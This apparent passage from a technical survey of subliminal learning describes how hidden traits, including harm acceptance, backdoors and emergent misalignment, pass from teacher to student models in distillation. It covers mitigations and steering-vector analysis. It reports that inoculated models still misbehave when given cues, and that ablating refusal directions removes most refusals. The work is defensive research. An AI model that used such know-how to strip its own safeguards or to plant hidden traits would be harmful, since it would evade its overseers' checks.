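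A model that rewrites the teacher's answers can also pass its own tendencies to the student. Ministral avoids harm in only 14% of the test scenarios, and the Qwen student avoided harm less often after training on answers Ministral had rewritten, regardless of which teacher wrote the originals.

Diluting the data with clean examples gives mixed results. When Prasanna and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the teacher's answers with the student's own, both the preference and the maths gain shrank. Tang and Yen instead replaced answers from the harm-accepting teacher with answers from the unmodified one, and accuracy did not fall significantly. The Qwen student became statistically indistinguishable from a student of the unmodified teacher once half the answers were clean, and the Granite student did once three quarters were. But a developer who already has a clean teacher of equal skill has little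 reason to use the harm-accepting one.

### Choosing a student with a different base

If the signal depends on weights that teacher and student share, a student from another model family should not pick it up. Prasanna and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data from the secret-keeping models. At its peak during training, this student admitted to the quirk in 18% of answers to direct questions, compared with 65% for students that shared the teacher's base. The 8B model is also much smaller, so the different base may not explain the whole gap. A 70B student that shared only the teacher's original pretraining, and had different later training, reached 63%, so shared pretraining was enough for transfer.

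However, using a different base model does not reliably prevent inheritance. The animal preference in the table passed from Qwen to Llama, and harm acceptance passed between model families in Tang and Yen's experiments. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that an animal preference transfers more easily than a quirk because it is a much simpler trait.

Changing model families also makes it harder to train on the teacher's probabilities, because the two models may divide text into different tokens. For their on-policy experiment with Granite, Tang and Yen had to split each answer into the smallest chunks that started and ended at token boundaries in both models, then compare the models' probabilities for each chunk.

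### Masking divergence tokens

A developer can leave selected tokens out of the loss without changing the text. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) identified the tokens in number sequences that matter most for inheritance. They called these divergence tokens because they occur where teachers with different traits would choose different ones.

Tang and Yen find them by giving both teachers the same question and the same answer up to some position, and recording which token each teacher considers most likely to come next. The position holds a divergence token if the teacher that wrote the answer predicts the token that is actually there and the other teacher predicts a different one. Masking changes the ordinary loss to

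$$L=-\sum_t m_t\log q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $q$ is the student's probability, and $m_t$ is 0 at divergence tokens and 1 elsewhere. The student still reads the masked tokens as context, but training does not push it to produce them.

About 2% of the tokens in the answers were divergence tokens. A keyword filter could not have found them, because none of the forty most common ones for either teacher related to harm or safety, and the same word could be a divergence token in one place and not in another. For example, "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its occurrences in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, but never in the harm-avoiding teacher's answers.

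As a control, Tang and Yen trained other students with the same number of tokens masked at random. The table gives each student's harm avoidance, with the gap in percentage points.

| Student | Tokens masked | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
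| Granite | None | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 |
| Granite | Random | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 |
| Granite | Divergence | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |

Masking divergence tokens narrowed the gap for both students without significantly changing their accuracy on held-out questions, but the evidence for narrowing is stronger for Granite. Tang and Yen trained the unmasked students with three random seeds, and the gap ranged from 18.7 to 27.7 points for Qwen and from 16.7 to 23.5 for Granite. Qwen's masked gap of 19.6 is within its unmasked range, so chance could explain the drop, while Granite's masked gap of 9.5 is well below its unmasked range.

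The Qwen figures have a further weakness for a developer who wants to remove harm acceptance, because the student of the harm-accepting teacher barely changed. Nearly all the change came from the student of the harm-avoiding teacher, which became less careful.

Divergence tokens also help explain why rewriting fails. After Qwen2.5-7B paraphrased the answers, about 64% of the words that had been divergence tokens were still divergence tokens, compared with 6% to 12% of randomly chosen words. Masking these tokens largely suppressed transfer in number sequences, but in worked answers a substantial part of the signal evidently lies outside them.

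The method needs a second teacher that differs from the first mainly in the trait. As with dilution, a developer whose second teacher lacks the trait could distil from that teacher instead.

### Inoculation prompting

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) proposed starting each training example with an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait. The developer trains the student on these examples as usual, then removes the instruction. In the simplest demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, and each example began with "You always speak in Spanish". Once this instruction was removed, the trained GPT-4.1 answered in English, often in capitals.

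The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. Suppose the next word in a training answer is "LOS", Spanish for "the", and the model chooses among four words with the invented probabilities below. The gradient on each word's logit is that word's probability, minus 1 if that word is the one in the training text.

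| Next word | Probability without the instruction | Gradient | Probability with the instruction | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.90 | +0.90 | 0.04 | +0.04 |
| THE | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.01 | +0.01 |
| los | 0.04 | +0.04 | 0.90 | +0.90 |
| LOS | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.05 | −0.95 |

Without the instruction, training mostly lowers the probability of "the", which teaches the model to write in Spanish. When the instruction is added, training mostly lowers the probability of "los" instead, so the model learns to write in capital letters and its choice of language barely changes.

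Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by first training a Qwen model to speak Spanish whenever its prompt was "You are Bob." That sentence then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The effect was weaker in a matching experiment in which "Alice" spoke in capitals. A separate paper by Wichers and colleagues, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), supports the explanation too, reporting that instructions which bring out the behaviour more strongly before training tend to work better as inoculations.

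The developer therefore has to know the trait well enough to describe it. When Prasanna and colleagues added instructions to their animal task, the preference transferred less when the instruction described it more specifically. Telling the student that it loved animals in general reduced the transfer much less than naming the owl did. None of the instructions noticeably affected the maths gains. An approximate description can sometimes be enough, as when Tan and colleagues blocked a backdoor with an instruction to be malicious only when the prompt contained "an unusual token", without saying which token.

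Knowing the trait does not help if instructions cannot get the student to show it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that instructions often failed to elicit harmful advice, possibly because the untrained model refused. Instructions were also weak for traits chosen because they were hard to produce with prompts.

A developer who doesn't know the trait might recover a description of it from the data. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) freeze a model's weights and train a short sequence of input vectors, in place of a system prompt, until the model predicts the dataset well. They then ask the model to state its system prompt, and search for the wording that best fits the data. On number sequences generated by teachers told to love a particular animal, the recovered text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. A developer could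 try such text as an inoculation, although Hu and colleagues present the method as a way to detect hidden traits. Their theoretical argument applies to teachers whose trait came from a prompt.

### Traits that return on a cue

An inoculated student may still have the trait and show it only in some contexts. Much of the evidence comes from studies of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues still brought out this behaviour in an inoculated model with the system prompt "You write secure code", the opposite of what it had learned to do.

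Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same weakness in dilution. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. It gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard test questions, but to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings. When they trained on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, coding cues could still bring back harmful behaviour. When they used inoculation, training on the model's own answers or including its reasoning in the data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

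Later versions of inoculation narrow the set of cues that trigger the trait. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) applies the instruction to only part of the data, and the trait appeared less than with ordinary inoculation in all 36 comparisons where the prompt did not ask for it. Users could still bring out the trait by typing the instruction, which produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). Replacing the instruction with a newly trained token that users cannot type lowered the rate to at most 8%, though one of the three models tested, OLMo, also lost part of the behaviour it was supposed to learn.

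These students have "dropped" the trait only in the weakest sense, and only on prompts without the cue. A developer also cannot list every cue in advance. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts which best revive a trait produce activations close to those of the inoculation instruction, and that this closeness predicts a prompt's effect better than text similarity does. A developer could therefore use activations to choose which prompts to test, even without using them in training.

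### Penalising early drift

The remaining method used during training doesn't require a description of the trait. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty that keeps the student's predictions close to those of the original model early in training:

$$L(t)=L_{\text{data}}+\lambda(t)\,L_{\text{KL}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{data}}$ is the ordinary loss on the teacher's text, and $L_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence from the original model's token probabilities to the student's, on the same text. In their three-pass training, the weight $\lambda$ stays at 1 for the first pass, then falls steadily to 0.5 at the end of the second and 0 at the end of the third. They call this liminal training. Each step needs an extra run of the original model.

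The experiments used five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, with teachers told to love an animal. On number sequences, ordinary training raised the average probability of naming the animal by 3.0 percentage points, and liminal training raised it by 0.2. On worked solutions to school maths problems, the increases were 3.3 points with ordinary training and 0.9 with liminal training, while maths accuracy rose by an average of 23.0 and 22.2 points respectively. Liminal training did less well on some individual models. Gemma-3-4B's probability of naming the wolf rose from 3% to 57% with ordinary training and still reached 23% with liminal training, and Llama-3-8B's maths gain was about 7 points smaller with liminal training.

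A second experiment used a teacher with a visible trait, solving maths problems in French. The student was Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the test questions were in English. The share of French answers is an average over training.

| Training | Answers in French | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| No penalty | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Penalty that fades after the first pass | 5.5% | 51.8% |
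| Penalty in the first pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Penalty in the last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Constant penalty | 4.3% | 38.2% |

An early penalty thus kept the answers in English but moderately reduced maths performance, while a late one did worse on both. In the animal experiments, liminal training was also more consistent than rewriting the prompts or freezing some of the model's layers. Stopping training early did not prevent transfer.

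Yanagisawa and colleagues' penalty limits the model's outputs, whereas Feng and colleagues penalised weight changes and found that this made subliminal learning stronger. The two results need not conflict, because a small change to the weights can produce a large change in outputs.

They do not know why an early penalty works. Their evidence also does not cover safety, because they could not reliably pass misalignment to students subliminally and so had nothing to suppress. The method reduces the teacher's influence without distinguishing wanted traits from unwanted ones, so a developer who wants a student to inherit the teacher's caution as well as its maths ability might lose the caution.

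### Preference training after distillation

A developer can also try to correct the finished student. Tang and Yen did this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. They used 5,000 pairs in which one answer was safer, and compared students of the harm-accepting teacher with students of the unmodified teacher.

| Student | Teacher | Harm avoidance before DPO | After DPO |
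|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unmodified | 45.6% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 39.3% |
| Granite | Unmodified | 44.7% | 72.5% |
| Granite | Harm-accepting | 28.1% | 65.5% |

DPO made every student more harm-avoiding but did not erase the teacher's effect. The gap between students of different teachers fell from 14.6 to 12.8 points for Qwen and from 16.6 to 7.0 for Granite. Whether the remaining gap matters depends on the developer's goal. After DPO, Granite's harm-accepting student was more careful than the unmodified teacher's student had been before DPO, but it also chose the efficient option less often when only property was at risk. Preference pairs written in the style of the test did not close the gap either. Ordinary fine-tuning on safety answers instead reduced harm avoidance to under 8% in all four students and lowered their accuracy.

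The improvement also depended on wording. In one test, an agent under pressure can turn to a harmful tool. When the tool had an openly harmful name, DPO reduced how often Granite's harm-accepting version chose it from 75% to 26% of tool-using scenarios. When the name was innocent, the share fell only from 86% to 70%, even though the tool's description still stated the harm.

### The standard for methods guided by internals

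For a simple preference, methods guided by internals have little room to improve on these results. Repeating a small sample reduced the animal preference to 2% with almost no downside, and it didn't require naming the animal. For a stylistic trait, an early penalty is a strong alternative to them, as is inoculation for a trait that the developer can describe and the student can act out.

Harm acceptance is harder to remove, since rewriting, masking and DPO all left part of it. Tang and Yen did not try inoculation, repetition or an early penalty, so the standard of comparison for such traits is still incomplete. A method that reads activations should be compared with those three and with masking, on both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the training data.

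Data-only methods are also poor at selecting among several hidden traits. Repetition and early penalties hold back wanted and unwanted traits alike. Inoculation and masking can target one trait, but the developer needs either an instruction the student will follow or a second teacher to specify it. An internal direction might specify a trait when the developer has neither, if that direction can be found in the teacher and separated from what the student should keep.

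## Finding a behaviour inside the teacher

To select a behaviour such as flattery by its internal representation, a developer first has to find something measurable in the teacher that corresponds to it. They collect text in which the teacher shows the behaviour and comparable text in which it does not, run the teacher on both, and look for a difference in its internal activity. The representation they find may be a direction, a set of sparse autoencoder features or a circuit. They then alter it and check whether the behaviour changes. This procedure only works for behaviours the developer can name. Finding unknown traits requires other methods, such as examining how training changed a model's weights.

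### A direction from the difference of means

Let $\bar h_+$ be the mean activation at one layer over the examples that show the trait, and $\bar h_-$ the mean over those that do not. The candidate vector and its direction are

$$v=\bar h_+-\bar h_-,\qquad d=\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Suppose a layer has only three numbers, and the developer has two examples of each kind.

| Example | Activation | Reading along *d* |
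|---|---|---|
| Trait, first | (5, 4, 2) | 6.2 |
| Trait, second | (3, 6, 0) | 6.6 |
| Neutral, first | (2, 1, 0) | 2.0 |
| Neutral, second | (0, 1, 2) | 0.8 |

The means are (4, 5, 1) and (1, 1, 1), so $v$ is (3, 4, 0). Dividing $v$ by its length, 5, gives $d$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third number varies between examples but has the same mean in both sets, so the third entry of $d$ is 0.

A new activation of (2, 3, 1) has a reading of 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6, a little under halfway from the neutral mean of 1.4 to the trait mean of 6.4. Ablating $d$ subtracts $3.6d$ and leaves (−0.16, 0.12, 1), which has a reading of zero. That is lower than the reading of either neutral example, so a gentler method sets the reading to the neutral mean of 1.4 instead, giving (0.68, 1.24, 1). Adding all of $v$ to the original activation gives (5, 7, 1), which has a reading of 8.6, higher than that of either trait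 example.

The subtraction also picks up any other difference between the two sets, such as topic or length, so researchers usually ask the model the same questions twice, once telling it to show the trait and once telling it not to.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, did this for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They steered the models by adding up to 2.5 times each vector, and gpt-oss-20b scored all the answers, including its own, from 0 to 100 for the trait. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits scored under 70 without steering and rose by at least 10 points with it. Another 24 scored 70 or more without steering and barely rose with it, and one trait fitted neither group. For gpt-oss-20b, the counts were 18, 29 and 5.

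The traits that were already strong included ethical behaviour and others a developer would probably want to keep. Adding a vector reveals little about these traits because their scores can hardly rise. A developer has to test them by removing the vector, which Zeng and colleagues did not do systematically.

For the last trait, evil, gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples needed to compute the vector. A vector from a less restricted fine-tune of the same model worked instead, and the original model's evil score peaked at 62. A teacher may therefore have a direction for a trait even if it refuses to demonstrate that trait.

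### Sparse autoencoder features

A mean difference combines everything that separates the two sets, and a sparse autoencoder can split that difference into parts with separate meanings. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to study what changes inside GPT-4o when training on bad advice makes it broadly malicious.

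They measured the average strength of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, on prompts that bring out misbehaviour, and took the 1,000 that rose most as candidates. They then added each candidate to the original GPT-4o, limiting the strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. Adding ten of these features produced the most misalignment, and subtracting them from the misaligned models reduced it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same test, adding and subtracting features, to open models, including Gemma 2 9B.

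The strongest of the ten features responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding this feature led GPT-4o to recommend illegal acts without making the model less accurate, whereas adding a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. A developer can therefore target behaviour more narrowly with features than with a single direction for "misalignment".

The comparison can also be made within a single model. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, ranked features by how much more often they were active on harmful requests the model refused than on harmless ones it answered. They averaged the directions of the top ten features and used random sets of features as a control.

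Either way, the developer needs an autoencoder for the teacher. Wang and colleagues also caution that their case was fairly easy, because they already knew the misbehaviour, could grade it automatically and were comparing models that differed only by a brief fine-tuning.

### Circuits

Directions and features do not show which components compute a behaviour. To find those, researchers use ablation and activation patching.

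Nief and colleagues used a version of this on Qwen students that had acquired a preference for an animal from training on number sequences. They switched the students' LoRA additions on and off at particular tokens and layers. Most of the preference remained when the additions were on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and very little remained when they were on everywhere except that word. At that word, the additions to the MLPs in the first half of the layers were enough to preserve the preference. This helps explain why such a preference can vanish when the system prompt changes.

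They then copied the outputs of these MLPs into the original model, which had no LoRA additions and a different system prompt. The preference appeared when they patched many of the token positions, but not when they patched the last one before the answer. This suggests that attention has to process the signal first.

A circuit found in a teacher is harder to use in distillation than a direction, because the developer still has to match the circuit's parts to components of the student.

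### Testing a candidate

A candidate has to be both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. It is sufficient if adding it to an input that does not show the behaviour produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it from an input that does show the behaviour stops the behaviour.

Steering is a lenient version of the first test because it can push a reading far outside its normal range, as in the example above. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) examined a published feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active when a question is about a person or film unfamiliar to the model. Steering with it in the published way raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Setting the feature, at one token, to a high value that it reaches naturally raised the share by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. Setting it to the much higher value that steering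 produces raised the share by 12 points.

They therefore propose copying the candidate's value between matched inputs, such as a question about a known film and one about an unknown film, and measuring how much of the natural difference in behaviour this reproduces. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, declined to answer questions about unknown subjects 45 percentage points more often than questions about known ones. Copying the value along a difference-of-means direction from "unknown" questions into "known" ones reproduced 89% of that gap, or about 40 points. Copying it from "known" questions into "unknown" ones removed only 7%, or about 3 points.

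| Candidate | Model | Share produced by adding | Share abolished by removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 features for subject–verb agreement | Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Known–unknown direction | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Known–unknown direction | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| One "unknown" feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| One "known" feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Only the agreement features passed both tests. Che and Li also ran a third test, in which they disrupted the model at an early stage, restored the candidate later and measured how much of the lost behaviour returned. Restoring the agreement features recovered 88% of the lost behaviour, compared with 26% for the Llama direction and 9% for the Gemma direction.

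Removing a candidate feature can have little effect even when the model uses it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) explains that ablating one feature understates its role because other features may represent the same information and the model may derive it again from other tokens. The effect also depends on where the developer removes a direction. In Che and Li's experiments, setting a refusal direction to zero at a single layer and token lowered refusals by 5 points, while ablating it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

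For a developer who wants to stop a trait from reaching the student, removal is the more important test. The Llama direction produces the behaviour well, but it would be a poor choice for this purpose, at least if the developer removed it only at that token.

### Subliminal learning as steering vector distillation

In June 2026, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues applied both tests to subliminal learning in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They propose that a system prompt such as "You love cats" affects the teacher much as a fixed steering vector would, and that a student trained on the teacher's numbers learns a similar vector.

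They measured one vector at each end. If $x$ is a request to continue a number sequence and $h$ is the activation, then

$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\operatorname*{mean}_x\big[h_{\text{base}}(\text{trait prompt},x)-h_{\text{base}}(\text{neutral prompt},x)\big],$$

$$v_{\text{student}}=\operatorname*{mean}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral prompt},x)-h_{\text{base}}(\text{neutral prompt},x)\big].$$

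The first vector measures how the trait prompt changes the base model, and the second measures how training changes the student. The cosine between them rose steadily during training, but stayed around 0.1 in students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers. Some of the similarity could come from the number task, which is the same for every trait. After the researchers subtracted the part common to all traits, each student vector still resembled its own teacher's vector and was nearly at right angles to most of the others.

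The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, with students trained by rank-8 LoRA on 10,000 sequences.

| Vector | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | Add it to the base model, without the trait prompt, and train a student on the resulting numbers | The student acquires the preference |
| Teacher's | Ablate it while keeping the trait prompt, and train a student on the resulting numbers | The student acquires almost none of the preference |
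| Student's | Add it to the base model without any training | The preference appears |
| Student's | In the trained student, reset the reading along it to the base model's value | Over half of the preference disappears |

The same pattern held when Blank and colleagues gave the teacher its preference by fine-tuning instead of a prompt. Ablating the teacher's vector prevented transfer, and ablating the student's removed over 80% of the preference. But adding either vector reproduced only 50% to 58% of it, so a single vector accounts for much of the effect but not all.

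This account also explains how a teacher can pass on a fondness for cats through numbers. Adding the vector makes a model talk about cats, but it also shifts the model's choice of numbers in ways specific to that model. Filtering removes the talk of cats but not these shifts. The student can predict the numbers better by acquiring the vector, which also makes it talk about cats. In line with this, adding half of the teacher's vector at one token improved the base model's predictions of the teacher's numbers by about a third as much as the trait prompt did.

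When the researchers steered the teacher with random vectors, students acquired those vectors too, but showed no recognisable trait. A student can therefore inherit an internal change that behavioural tests miss.

### Predicting which traits transfer

If the student acquires the teacher's vector, a trait should transfer only when that vector can produce the trait. Blank and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-7B by steering the base model towards each of 16 animals and separately training a student for each one. How often the steered model named an animal correlated at 0.752 with how often the student did. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, steering never produced the preference, and none of the four transferred. Steering worked well for peacocks, but that preference transferred only after ten passes over the data, not the usual two.

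A developer can thus screen a named trait before training any student by computing the trait's vector and steering with it. The screen is far from certain because the evidence for it comes from animal preferences and number sequences. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* states that there is not yet a reliable way to predict which traits a training process will pass on.

Counting answers can also miss a weak effect. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (Feng, 2026) describes a run in which the student almost never named the cat during the first thousand training steps, although the probability it assigned to "cat" had been rising from the start. A developer with access to the probabilities should measure them directly.

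The prediction applies only to students that share the teacher's base model. A student built on Qwen2.5-7B, the same base as its teacher, named the cat 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0% before training. In Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. Three animal preferences also did not transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, a model from another family. OLMo's own trait vectors made it worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same traits, so acquiring those traits does not help an OLMo student predict the numbers.

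Ordinary text can still carry a trait between model families, as in Tang and Yen's experiments. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports this for positive feelings about Catholicism or New York City. A low score on the steering screen does not rule out that kind of transfer.

### The roles of LoRA and the optimiser

A steering vector is a simple change, and a low-rank addition to the weights can easily approximate one. Nief and colleagues found that, at ranks below 64, the largest component of the LoRA update alone recovered most of the preference. Under full fine-tuning, students of teachers steered with a vector still moved towards that vector, with cosines above 0.3, but more weakly than under LoRA.

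Blank and colleagues saw no transfer of animal preferences under full fine-tuning, possibly because of their data. Full fine-tuning needs many different sequences to transfer a preference, and Feng found that they had generated theirs with a single random seed, which made the sequences less varied.

In Blank and colleagues' experiments, transfer also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The preference transferred with Adam, the usual choice for language models, but not with plain gradient descent, even when both fitted the numbers equally well. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a weight with gradients around 10 moves a thousand times as far as one with gradients around 0.01. Adam divides each step by the typical size of that weight's gradients, so those two weights move about equally far.

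They traced the difference to a small share of LoRA weights whose very large gradients drowned out a weak but consistent push towards the teacher's vector. When they froze the 10% of weights with the largest gradients and gave the rest equal step sizes, the preference transferred without Adam.

Adam helps transfer but is probably not essential to it, so switching optimisers is not a dependable way to block a trait. Nief and colleagues obtained transfer with plain gradient descent after tuning its settings, and Tang, Anand and Paulo obtained it in a small Pythia model. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce Nief and colleagues' result.

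### Why recovering the vector takes so much data

Subliminal learning from text usually takes tens of thousands of examples. Either a small dataset contains too little information about the trait, or noise hides the information. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, October 2026) presents strong evidence that noise hides it.

They reduced the problem to a single vector. The teacher was a frozen Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-2-9B with a known vector $\Delta_T$ added at most of its layers. The student was the same frozen model with its own vector, which started at zero and was the only part trained. They compared sequence distillation with logit distillation on the same sequences of numbers. Logit distillation recovered $\Delta_T$ almost exactly from a few hundred sequences, while sequence distillation fell well short even with tens of thousands. A few hundred sequences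 must therefore contain enough information about the trait.

This difference was not visible at the first training step. Both methods produced nearly the same gradient, which matched $\Delta_T$ poorly because the vector influences the student only through its effect on the predicted numbers. To a first approximation, the first step with logit distillation is proportional to $F\Delta_T$, where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each change to the vector alters those predictions. Parts of $\Delta_T$ that have little effect on the predictions therefore contribute little to the gradient.

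Further steps gradually undo this distortion. Let $\lambda$ be the strength with which $F$ registers some direction, $\delta$ the teacher's component along it, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\xi$ the sampling error from having text instead of probabilities. After $k$ steps the student's component is

$$\big[1-(1-\eta\lambda)^k\big]\Big(\delta-\frac{\xi}{\lambda}\Big).$$

With logit distillation, $\xi$ is zero, so the student eventually reaches $\delta$. With text, $\xi$ has a variance of about $\lambda/N$ for $N$ training tokens, and dividing $\xi$ by a small $\lambda$ magnifies it. In an invented example, the learning rate is 1 and the teacher has a component of 1 along each of two directions, one strong ($\lambda=1$) and one weak ($\lambda=0.01$).

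| Steps | Signal, strong direction | Signal, weak direction | Typical error, weak direction, 100 tokens | Typical error, weak direction, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

After one training step, the student has learned almost nothing along the weak direction. By 500 steps it has learned nearly all of the signal, but with 100 tokens of training text the error is as large as the signal. Only more data reduces this error, because extra passes over the same text repeat it.

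Training on text should therefore have a best stopping point, and more data should delay it. With 500 sequences, Chen and colleagues found the smallest error after 100 steps. Each doubling of the data moved the best point later, to 190, 330, 560 and then 880 steps. Sampling more answers to the same 500 prompts worked as well as adding new prompts. Gemma students recovered their vectors less fully than Qwen students, and more of Gemma's trait vectors lay along weak directions.

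The account fits Prasanna and colleagues' finding that repeating a small sample transfers little of an animal preference. It also means a small dataset gives little protection if the student trains on the teacher's probabilities. Chen and colleagues have not tested whether the mathematics holds for prompted teachers, or for students trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning, where the changes are larger and less linear.

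### Behaviours that no single direction captures

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) points out that successful steering does not establish that refusal has a single direction, although many studies treat it that way. Joad and colleagues computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, ranging from hate speech to questions with missing information, and found that the directions differed. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

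Removing the directions distinguished them, whereas adding any of them made the models refuse more of everything, including harmless requests. Ablating the direction for safety refusals eliminated most refusals of harmful requests, but the models still declined 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. Sparse autoencoders revealed a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and others specific to one kind. A developer who wants the student to keep some refusals and lose others should therefore target a set of features or several directions.

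A fixed vector also describes a backdoor or a skill poorly, because it adds the same thing to every input. A backdoor depends on a trigger, and different maths problems take different steps to solve. A circuit is a more natural target for these behaviours, but researchers have tested few circuits this thoroughly. The agreement features that passed both of Che and Li's tests cover one grammar rule in a model with 70 million parameters.

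## Testing whether wanted and unwanted behaviours can be separated

A developer who has found a direction for an unwanted trait can remove it from the teacher or try to keep the student from learning it. The main objection is that the same direction may also be part of a behaviour the student should keep. If so, dropping the trait damages that behaviour, and selecting by internal representation may separate the two no better than filtering the data does.

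### What projection does to a neighbouring direction

Suppose a teacher represents helpfulness along a unit vector $a$ and flattery along a unit vector $b$, and the cosine between them is 0.6. Projecting out $b$ changes $a$ to

$$a'=a-(a\cdot b)\,b=a-0.6b,\qquad \lVert a'\rVert^2=1-0.6^2=0.64.$$

The projection removes 36% of the squared length of $a$. An activation that contains only helpfulness, at strength 1, now has a reading of 0.64 along $a$. In general, when two directions have a cosine of $c$, projecting out one removes a fraction $c^2$ of the other's squared length, which is 1% at 0.1, 16% at 0.4 and 81% at 0.9. The refusal directions that Joad and colleagues compared in Gemma-2-9B typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, so ablating one would remove about 16% to 36% of another's squared length.

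The behaviour can weaken by more or less than the reading does. If later layers respond to any reading above 0.5, a fall from 1 to 0.64 leaves the behaviour unchanged. If their threshold is 0.7, the same fall switches the behaviour off.

With only two known directions, a slanted projection works better. Let $b_\perp=(b-0.6a)/0.8$, the unit vector for the part of $b$ at right angles to $a$. Helpfulness has no reading along $b_\perp$, so $(h\cdot b_\perp)/0.8$ gives the strength of flattery alone, and subtracting that multiple of $b$ from the activation $h$ removes all the flattery and none of the helpfulness. However, the division also amplifies noise from other features that contribute to the reading, by a factor of 1.25 here and 3.2 at a cosine of 0.95. Helpfulness also still has a reading of 0.6 along $b$, so later layers that detect flattery along $b$ may still register some.

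So developers can manage overlap between two directions they know about, but it is harder to manage overlap among thousands of features, most of which nobody has identified.

### Where the overlap comes from

A layer with $M$ dimensions has room for at most $M$ directions at right angles to one another, so under superposition some must overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, use a standard result, the Welch bound, for how much. Among $N$ unit vectors in $M$ dimensions, the largest cosine, ignoring its sign, is at least

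$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}.$$

Twelve features in four dimensions give a bound of 0.43. One study found roughly 28,700 features in 1,024 dimensions in a small language model, which gives a bound of only 0.03. Projecting out a direction with that cosine removes about a tenth of a percent of the other feature's squared length. A lack of dimensions therefore doesn't force two particular features in a wide model to have a cosine of 0.6. When they do, the features are probably related, or the training data did little to reward separating them.

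Small overlaps can still add up. If 218 features of equal strength are active on a token, and each overlaps the flattery direction by 0.03 with a random sign, together they typically shift the measurement along that direction by about 0.45 times the strength of one feature. Ablating the direction then removes the other features' combined contribution along with the flattery.

Projection can also make features look less separable than they are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two features that share a single dimension. If one raises the value on that dimension, the other lowers it, and the two are rarely active together, a network can detect the first from positive values and the second from negative ones, although no linear readout recovers more than half the variance of each. Projecting out the dimension destroys both features, while setting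 only positive values to zero removes the first and keeps the second.

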